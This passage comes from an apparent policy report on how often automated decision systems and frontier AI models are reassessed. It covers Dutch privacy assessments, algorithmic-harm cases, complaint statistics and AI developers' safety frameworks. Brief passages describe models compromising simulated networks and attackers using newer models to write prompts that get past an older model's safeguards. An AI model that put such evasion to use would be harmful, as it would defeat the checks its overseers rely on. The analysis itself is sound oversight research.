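The Dutch government's assessments of Microsoft and Google are the strongest European case for repeating assessments. In 2018 the Ministry of Justice and Security commissioned a consultancy, Privacy Company, to examine the version of Microsoft Office installed on government computers, which was already in wide use. The consultants analysed the data the software sent back to Microsoft and found that the company was collecting information about how individual employees used programs such as Word and Outlook, without properly informing them. They identified eight high risks.

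The ministry then negotiated with Microsoft, which changed its software and its contract with the government. In 2019 the consultants tested the result and concluded that the eight risks had been dealt with in the installed version, provided that administrators chose the right settings. They also examined Office's mobile apps and browser version, which lacked some of the improvements. At least three of the iPhone apps, which the first round had not covered, were sending data about their use to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour.

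Later rounds covered other products. An assessment of Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint, published in 2022, found one high risk, which was that US authorities might access very sensitive data. The government's assessment of Google's office software, published in 2021, listed eight high risks still unresolved after a first round of talks. That summer, the government and Google agreed on how to reduce them.

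Much of this success came from widening the scope, so it doesn't show that repeating the same assessment finds new harms. These also weren't automated decision systems. The harm was mostly hidden data collection, which had probably been going on before anyone looked, and data leaving a computer is much easier to detect than a feedback loop. Even so, the 2019 round, unlike Snap's early updates, checked whether promised repairs worked and looked for the same problem in places nobody had yet examined.

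Testing mattered because a questionnaire would have relied on Microsoft's own description of its data collection, which was incomplete. Bargaining power also mattered, because the ministry negotiated for hundreds of thousands of government workers and even Microsoft could not easily ignore a customer that might advise them all to stop using a product. A town council or small hospital that found the same data flows would probably have had to accept them or go without the software.

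The Dutch government also published the reports in Dutch and English. Other customers could use the findings without paying for the tests, and anyone could compare one round with the next. Publication made it awkward for the suppliers to leave a known risk in place, and for the government to drop the subject. This series of DPIAs is one of the best documented and also one of the most effective. Publicity may have contributed to its success, but it also made that success easier to see.

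The Dutch government was skilled at assessing software it bought, but the childcare benefits affair shows that it did not assess every system it ran itself with the same skill.

### A similar duty in the AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate assessment of fundamental rights. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong. They must update this information if they consider, during use, that any of it has changed or is out of date. This duty depends at least as much on the organisation's own awareness as Article 35(11) does, and it also sets no fixed interval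 for review. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, until December 2027 at the latest. Even with the original date, organisations would have had only four months' experience of the assessment by December 2026. Hansen and colleagues note that it overlaps with the DPIA and that researchers have built a tool for reusing answers between the two. Reusing answers would save time but can also repeat a mistake, as Snap's four identical entries show.

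### What regulators could find out

Regulators could answer much of this question with powers they already have. An organisation must hand over its DPIA when the regulator asks, and Snap's case shows that a regulator can also obtain earlier versions and the working documents behind them. A national authority could randomly select 200 high-risk systems that have been running for at least three years and request every version of each system's DPIA, along with complaints, error rates and records of software updates.

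For each system, inspectors would first use the complaints and operating records to work out whether and when the risk had changed, without looking at the later DPIAs. They would then check whether the organisation had noticed the change, how long it took to start a review, and what it did in response. If the risk had changed in 60 of the 200 systems, the estimated share of changes that prompted a review would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a trigger that usually works from one that usually fails.

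Inspectors should distinguish changes that organisations made themselves from changes they did not make. If organisations responded promptly to new purposes and new software but missed most changes in applicants or error rates, the remedy would be monitoring, plus a review by a fixed date in case monitoring misses something. If they missed even their own changes, regulators would have more reason to impose penalties than to write further guidance.

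The same sample could be used to compare organisations that review every year with those that wait for a change. Careful organisations may be more likely to choose a yearly review, so a better record among them wouldn't prove that the schedule was responsible. A regulator could avoid this problem by assigning some organisations a review date at random and leaving the others to follow Article 35(11). If the first group found and repaired clearly more harms before anyone complained, the regulators would have good grounds for restoring a deadline like the one they dropped in 2017, and probably for making it shorter than three years.

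## Who found the known harms first?

In two of four well-documented cases of harm from automated decision systems, the organisation running the system found the problem itself, and in the other two, outsiders exposed it. Both organisations that found their own problems had compared their system's results for different groups in real use, but only one acted quickly.

### Four cases compared

| | Dutch childcare benefits | UK benefit advances | Epic's sepsis predictor | Amsterdam's Smart Check |
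|---|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The tax office treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud | The model referred some groups for checks more often, although staff did not reject more of those referrals | The model missed most sepsis patients and often raised false alarms | After the city corrected a bias against foreign applicants, the model wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants and women |
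| Assessment before launch | No known test for bias | Unpublished equalities assessment of the trials | The developer's own tests | Bias tests on real applications, with no consequences for applicants |
| Reassessment due | No fixed date | Yes, regular fairness analyses | Left to each hospital | Yes, after the pilot |
| Who found the harm | Parents, lawyers, an ombudsman and journalists, then the regulator | The department | University researchers | The city |
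| Time to discovery | About seven years, until the regulator reported on the model | Unclear, but by July 2023 | About three years | Less than six months |
| What followed | A parliamentary inquiry and the government's resignation | A decision in 2025 to retrain the model, which stayed in use | A new version in 2022, though many hospitals kept the old one | The city shelved the model |

In 2013, the Dutch tax office began using a model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. Staff then stopped payments or demanded years of benefit back, sometimes over small paperwork errors. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people and that the government later introduced a public register of algorithms. The National Ombudsman took up parents' complaints in 2017, but parents could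 see only the repayment demands, not the risk scores. The model's use of nationality became clear only when the data protection authority investigated. The authority called the tax office's approach "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation" (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024), and the government resigned in January 2021.

At least one tax office insider, the legal adviser Sandra Palmen, warned in a March 2017 memo that the office had mistreated a group of these parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. A scheduled review might have given her warning a more formal hearing, but the warning would still have gone to the same organisation.

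In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, an advance on their first payment. A machine-learning model refers the riskiest requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* records a minister telling Parliament that the department had done an equalities assessment of the trials but would not publish their results. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* reports that the department tested the model's fairness several times from at least July 2023 and found statistically significant disparities each time. The public learned this only in late 2024, when Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained documents under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an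 11-page analysis that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In that analysis, the department saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment.

The department published its next assessment itself. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compared how often the model referred each group with how often staff then rejected the request. Both rates were higher for claimants under 35 than for those aged 35 to 44, which the department took as a sign that the model was finding real fraud. In some other age groups, the model referred more people but staff rejected a smaller share of them. It also referred more foreign nationals than UK nationals, and staff rejected the same share of each. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime.

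Some of these data were unusually good because staff also receive randomly chosen requests and aren't told which ones the model selected, so its scores can't influence their decisions. But age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department could measure, because fewer than 70% of the referred claimants had answered its equality questions. The harm was also much milder than in the Dutch case, with a median delay of one day for legitimate requests that the model referred. The case only partly meets the test for a catch. The department found the disparities before outsiders did, but it didn't announce any change in response until two years later, after the charity had exposed them.

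Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of only 0.63 (0.5 is no better than guessing) across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, which also reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients.

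This weakness probably existed from the start, so a hospital could have found it by testing the model on its own patients at launch. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that many hospitals install such tools without doing so. They tested Epic's second version, released in 2022, at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would need to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At the thresholds that catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged would not have sepsis.

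Many healthcare organisations were slow to replace the first version of Epic's model after the criticism was published. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still had the first. The University of Michigan's hospital seems to have relied on the first version for alerts until late 2024, more than three years after the university's researchers published their criticism. The researchers were insiders at a hospital that used the model but did not work for Epic, so their study counts as an internal catch only if the hospital, rather than the vendor, is responsible for reassessing the model.

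Amsterdam built Smart Check to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on an analysis that the journalists ran with the city's help. It describes how the city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city changed the weights of cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared.

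From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications, and the people it flagged could face real investigations. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly improved. The city had promised in the national Algorithm Register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, and in late November it shelved the model.

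This is the clearest catch of the four. Journalists had requested the city's documents in January 2023, so the city knew they were interested, but it made the comparison and stopped the project itself. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias had reversed. Three months is a short period, so chance may have played a part. The training data were also unrealistic, since more than half the cases were labelled as worth investigating, while staff normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. Whatever the cause, a careful test on eleven months of real applications had failed to predict which groups the corrected model would disadvantage, which is a good reason to check again soon after launch.

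The city's finding also depended on the measure it chose. Of the applicants the first model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly. A reviewer who looked only at flagged people would have concluded that the model was harsher on the Dutch. Amsterdam's first model might have passed the UK department's test, because it flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and was right about them more often.

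Rotterdam, which had a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that gender and neighbourhood might be influencing the scores, according to the magazine Compact. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found the bias before launch by examining the categories it gave the model.

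### An outside auditor that returns every year

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the government, regularly examines algorithms. Its first audit on the subject, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), called for continuous monitoring. The Court also drew up a list of basic requirements and tested nine algorithms against them for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Six did not meet all the requirements. The Court had deliberately looked for algorithms with large effects or a high risk of irresponsible use, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail.

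Most of the faults were missing controls. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. The national identity office could not verify that a supplier's algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could have led to discrimination. Neither finding proves that anyone suffered harm, but an auditor can find a missing bias check much more quickly than it can measure bias.

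The Netherlands Court of Audit makes recommendations, and ministers decide what to do about them. The minister responsible for digital affairs acted immediately in 2022, but the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. By February 2025, the Court was examining three algorithms a year, according to a letter to parliament from a junior interior minister (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025).

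One of the Court's most recent subjects was iTrechter, a system the police use to search number-plate camera data for suspicious patterns. In May 2026, the Court reported that the police at least partly controlled most of the 48 possible risks it examined (*Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, published under the Court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer). Each search profile expires within a year, and a prosecutor must approve it before use. But the police had never done the data protection assessment that the law requires, and they did not record what happened after the system sent alerts to the motorway team that the Court studied. An officer who renews a profile therefore has little evidence of whether it works. The Court later told a parliamentary committee that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination (Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*,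 2026).

Such audits are thorough, but they cover few systems. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these, and they did not know whether 35% of those in use were meeting expectations. Excluding 167 experiments and 141 discontinued systems leaves about 125. At three a year, the Court would need more than 40 years to examine each of them once. Other inspectors examine some of the systems the Court does not reach. For example, DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (February 2026) reported on an inspection of the algorithms the probation service used to judge whether prisoners were likely to reoffend.

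### How individual reports become evidence

People affected by a system can draw attention to it long before an audit, but one person's complaint cannot establish that the system harms a whole group. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) work out when many complaints together can do so. Their statistical test could be applied to reports from the kind of public channel that some of them later proposed for AI systems.

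Whoever runs the channel must know each group's share of all the people exposed to the system, written μ⁰. The test is whether the group's share of the reports, μ, exceeds μ⁰ by more than a chosen factor β:

H₀: μ < βμ⁰, against H₁: μ > βμ⁰

If a group makes up 10% of benefit claimants and β is 1.5, the test looks for strong evidence that the group files more than 15% of the reports. That alone would not prove that the group suffers more harm, because some groups may simply complain more readily. The following equation separates the two explanations:

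μ/μ⁰ = RR × (ρ_G/ρ)

The relative risk, RR, is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. ρ_G is the number of reports per harm in the group, and ρ is the number of reports per harm across everyone. If the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, its RR is at least β/b. With β = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 20% more often than average.

Reports arrive one at a time, and repeating an ordinary significance test after each one will eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues instead use a method that works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary €1 for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. With the stake at its maximum in the example above, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group files exactly 15% of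 the reports, the money stays the same on average (0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1).

Ville's inequality, a mathematical result, then guarantees that the money has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching €200. An administrator who follows 20 groups and flags any that reaches €200 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many reports arrive. If the group files 30% of the reports, its money typically grows by about 7% with each report and reaches €200 after about 75 reports. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so in practice the method adjusts it as reports arrive.

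Dai and colleagues tried this on reports to the US vaccine safety database of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β = 2 and 29 groups defined by age and sex, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. The researchers had an advantage because they already knew which side effect to look for. The database also includes reports that doctors and manufacturers have to file, and few automated decision systems have a similar requirement.

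The second example, a simulation with 2019 US mortgage data, is closer to automated decisions. A refusal counted as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With 115 groups and β = 1.2, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who reported. The first group it flagged suffered harmful refusals about 65% to 70% more often than average. At β = 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. A quicker test was less reliable. When people in poor financial health reported most often, the first group it flagged at β = 1.6 was, on average, only 5% more likely than average to suffer a harmful refusal.

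### Harms that nobody knows to report

The same equation shows when the method fails. Suppose a system harms one group at twice the average rate, but the group files half as many reports per harm because fewer of its members realise what happened. Then μ/μ⁰ = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the group's share of the reports matches its share of the population, and collecting more reports would not reveal the disparity.

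People often don't know that a system has assessed them. The Dutch parents knew that the tax office wanted its money back, but not that their nationality had raised their risk score. A British claimant whose advance arrives a day late will probably blame ordinary paperwork. The official handling the request doesn't know whether the model selected it either.

In the mortgage simulation, at least 10% of the wrongly refused applicants filed a report. If only one in a thousand did, 500 reports would require 500,000 wrongful refusals. Organisations could raise the share by telling people when a system has influenced a decision and where to report a problem. They would also need demographic data on their applicants. The UK department could run the test by age, but not reliably by ethnicity, because so many equality questions were unanswered.

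### What the published cases leave out

Published cases also can't show what share of harms outsiders find first, because internal discoveries usually stay private. Suppose internal reviewers find 60 harms first and outsiders find 20. If 5% of the internal discoveries and 90% of the outside ones become public, the published cases will include 3 internal discoveries and 18 outside ones. Outsiders will then appear to have made 86% of the discoveries, when they actually made 25%.

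Two of the four cases could easily have been missing from the record. The UK department's early findings became public because a charity requested them, and Amsterdam's model is so well documented because the city gave journalists its code and data. A privacy commissioner drew attention to ArriveCAN, a regulator to Snap's chatbot, and university researchers to pymetrics. Databases of AI incidents don't solve the problem because, as Dai and colleagues point out, their entries are typically news events. They add that failures that make a popular post are more likely to appear in social media complaints than those that affect only a few users.

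Secrecy can also keep outsiders from finding harms. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions went to court to keep details of its model's data risks secret. The public record may therefore understate how much outsiders could discover with access, even though it exaggerates their share of past discoveries.

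Given this selection problem, nobody has the figures to support the claim that outsiders find most harms. But the childcare benefits affair is enough to show that organisations sometimes miss or ignore serious harms until outsiders expose them, however many harms other organisations have quietly fixed. Selection also can't explain the sequence of events in the UK, where the department had its findings on file long before it announced a change. That case suggests that outsiders can be useful even when they discover nothing new, because publicity may make an organisation act on what it already knows.

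### Counting the harms that stayed private

To correct the record, researchers would have to choose the systems before knowing which had caused harm. The 433 systems in the Court of Audit's survey would be a better starting point than the public register, which contained only 5% of them. Organisations had stopped using 141 of the 433, and said that 82 of these had performed as expected or better. In some of the other 59 cases, a team may have noticed a fault and switched the system off without announcing it. For each system, researchers would need to know when the first sign of trouble appeared, who noticed it, and what the organisation did next.

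They could also estimate how many harms nobody found, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the organisations' records list 40 harms. Independent testers who haven't seen those records find 30, of which 12 are also in the records. The records therefore contain 40% of the harms the testers found. If they contain the same share of all harms, there are 100 in total, and neither search found 42 of them. The true number is probably higher, because the most obvious harms are easy for both sides to find, which makes each search look more complete than it is.

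## How often frontier models are reassessed after release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Unlike a benefits agency's fraud model, which only scores claims, it may write software for one customer and answer medical questions for another. Developers assess these models mainly before release. Rules for what happens afterwards must specify both how soon a developer must assess a new model and how soon it must reassess an unchanged model when its tools, users or surroundings change. As of December 2026, most rules are fairly clear about when to assess new models but vague about when to reassess existing ones.

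### Why an unchanged model needs another look

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, explains why a test result can become outdated. Before release, testers try to find the limit of what a model can do by using the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

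Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks at launch, and its developer requires extra safeguards at 40%. A year later, outside programmers publish a better scaffold, and the same model completes 45% of the tasks with it. The model has crossed the threshold even though the developer has no new model to assess.

The risk can also fall. Software companies may fix the flaws the model could exploit, or a rival may release a stronger model, in which case withdrawing the old one would protect almost no one. A second assessment could therefore justify either looser or stricter safeguards.

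### What the companies promise

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the clearest timetable. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. Each report must describe the models' capabilities and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain any notable changes to the safeguards since the last one. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, the analysis is due within 30 days.

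This timetable applies to the reports, not to the tests behind them. Anthropic must include evaluation results for each model, but the policy doesn't specify how recent they must be. A report published in December could rely on tests run before the model's release that January.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that has reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also request one. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it judged the risks correctly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes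 that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher and argues that the policy contains no hard commitments, only soft ones and aspirations.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over more thorough ones. Canada's officials had a similar problem when they had to review their directive every six months. Anthropic's 2024 policy also required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The current policy no longer sets a date for new tests.

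Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI evaluates every frontier model it plans to release. It re-evaluates an existing model if a significant change in how it offers the model means the earlier findings no longer reasonably apply. The framework's examples are letting customers train the model further, releasing the model's weights and adding major features, all of which are changes OpenAI makes itself. The framework sets no fixed date for retesting a released model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

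The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with European and Californian law. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if any one of the following is true:

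- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice.

This rule is circular in the same way as the GDPR's duty to review, because OpenAI can't know that a model's capabilities are unchanged without testing them. OpenAI partly addresses this with lighter evaluations, which it "may from time to time" run when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed.

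Older models could also miss the six-monthly decision entirely. If OpenAI released a stronger model every four months and counted only the newest as one of its most capable, each model would lose that status before its six-month date, even if millions of people still used it.

When OpenAI approves a model under the framework, it records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risk. This could work well for reassessing older models. If OpenAI wrote, for example, that approval depended on the model failing at least 60% of certain hacking tasks, staff would know exactly what to check later.

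Google DeepMind leaves more to its own discretion. Its 2025 framework allowed the company to update its safeguards "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Neither phrase commits the company to a date for these updates or evaluations.

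These frameworks also focus mainly on catastrophes. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and its Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold. A model that made hiring slightly less fair at thousands of companies would probably not trigger a review under either. Anthropic addresses less extreme harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects, which are separate from the Risk Reports.

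### What governments require

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. OpenAI's six-monthly decision is part of how it applies the Code. OpenAI also promises to update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident could all undermine that basis. This trigger is broader than the one in the Preparedness Framework because it can cover changes that customers make, if OpenAI learns of them. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code also requires independent outside evaluators to take part in testing.

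California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models, normally every three months. The law's most frequent regular reporting therefore covers internal use, not customers' use of released models. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as violating a framework.

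A developer's promise to test a model "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break because, unlike a promise to test every six months, it sets no date to miss. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so missing the deadline for a Risk Report might not break California law.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version that the governor and legislators agreed on in December 2025, large developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and review their safety frameworks yearly. According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 315 in Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. If a company had made promises about its old models, such an audit could establish whether it had kept them, but the audit could not do this for a company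 that had made no such promises.

The federal arrangement is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under an accord signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled the standard they should apply. The December deadline is for hiring auditors, not for retesting models.

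| Rule | Trigger | Interval | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Release of a significantly more capable model; a much riskier internal model | Risk Report every 3–6 months | The public, with redactions; at least 200 staff see the full text | None; voluntary |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | New frontier model; significant change in how OpenAI offers an old one | No fixed date for new tests | Internal advisory group and leaders; the public, for major releases | None; voluntary |
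| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (2025 text) | Monitoring shows a need, in the company's judgment | No fixed date for updating safeguards | Authorities, if the company sees a material risk to public safety | None; voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | Decision on an update every 6 months | The EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
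| California: SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries normally every 3 months | The public; summaries go to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Serious safety incident | Framework yearly | The public; incident reports go to the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | None for released models in the December announcement | One deadline: auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Outside auditors | None; voluntary |

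### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

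Several of the criteria concern what happens after the first assessment.

| What the framework should commit to | Highest scores | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models at a stated frequency | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | 7 of 12 |
| Checking that safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI 43% | 6 of 12 |
| Tracking outside changes, such as attackers' abilities | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | 10 of 12 |
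| Looking for new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere 50% | 9 of 12 |
| Adding newly found risks to the company's risk analysis | Meta 75% | 10 of 12 |

The last two rows come closest to measuring a search for emergent harms, and scores in them have little relation to a company's overall score. Cohere came last overall, with 8%, yet shared the highest score for looking for new risks. The high scores need some qualification, because Cohere concentrates on security flaws, and Meta's process for adding a new risk starts only when a model could carry out a dangerous scenario from beginning to end.

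Stelling and colleagues rated only the published frameworks, so a company that monitors its models closely but publishes little about it would score badly. They also rated whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one. Anthropic scored 100% for frequency on version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, but that score doesn't mean a six-month interval was short enough. The raters were also not fully independent, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third among the twelve companies.

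Other researchers have paid too little attention to reassessment after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, for example, is a long survey of the field, but it leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable.

### Six months is a long time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. A model first compromised the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. Less than eight months later, on 1 December, the institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. Real attacks would be harder, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the later tests ran with the models' safeguards switched off.

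In a period of that length, a company reporting every six months publishes one or two reports, and one reporting every three months publishes two or three. A yearly review might not take place at all. How soon readers learn of a change also depends on how long a report takes to write. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be up to 30 days out of date when published. If reports come every six months and a change occurs at a random time, readers would learn of it about four months later on average, and seven months later at worst. With reports every three months, the delay would be about two and a half months on average and four at worst. These figures assume that the company notices the change at the first opportunity.

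Judgments about a single model can change even faster. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its highest risk level for cyberattacks. By 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. The judgment changed in 25 days, before release, when developers examine a model most closely. If the model had already been on sale, the same finding might not have appeared until the next scheduled report, months later.

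The rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It published a list of changes with each version, which is good practice, but two consecutive Risk Reports may still follow different rules. Readers then have to work out whether a model's risk changed or only the way Anthropic describes it.

The institute's results are stronger evidence about new models than about old ones. They suggest that the conditions an old model operates in can change within one reporting period, though they don't show that any model became better at hacking after release. For example, an attacker could use a newer model to write prompts that get past an older model's safeguards. A developer that tested those safeguards in April would have reason to test them again by December, even if the model's own abilities hadn't changed.

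Companies can reply that they don't wait for reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists monitoring among its measures for released models, and OpenAI's governance framework says the company learns of possible incidents from automated checks, employees, users, regulators and the press. These methods are much better than a twice-yearly report at catching known dangers, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, but not at catching unforeseen ones. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to monitor less.

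### When the tools change but the model doesn't

Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as a company's own risk assessors. They argue that any fixed-length assessment soon goes out of date, because developers keep changing the tools, permissions and monitoring around their models. Event-based reviews would help, but evaluators would usually depend on the developer to report the events. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They are mainly concerned with how companies use models internally, but the argument applies at least as well to customers, who change their tools without asking the developer.

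A developer might release a model in January and leave it unchanged through June. In March, thousands of businesses could connect it to their email and payment systems, and in June, outside programmers could publish a scaffold that lets it work unattended for a whole day.

Neither change would require a new report under California's law, because the developer has not substantially modified the model. The March change could require an update under OpenAI's governance framework if OpenAI noticed it and judged that it had materially increased the risk. After the June change, OpenAI would reassess its evaluation methods "as needed" under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic would have to cover the model in its next Risk Report, so only its policy among these sets a firm date for reassessing the model. But Anthropic could still base that assessment on January's test results.

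A developer could close much of this gap without writing a new assessment each time. Every three months, it could rerun its most important tests on each widely used model, once with the scaffold from launch and once with the best one now available. If the model scored 20% with the old scaffold and 45% with the new one, the better scaffold would explain the difference. If the score with the old scaffold had also changed since launch, the developer would know that either the model or the test had changed. The tests would not show who was using the model or for what, so the developer would also need to examine a sample of real use.

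## Harms found in released frontier models, and which lessons carry over

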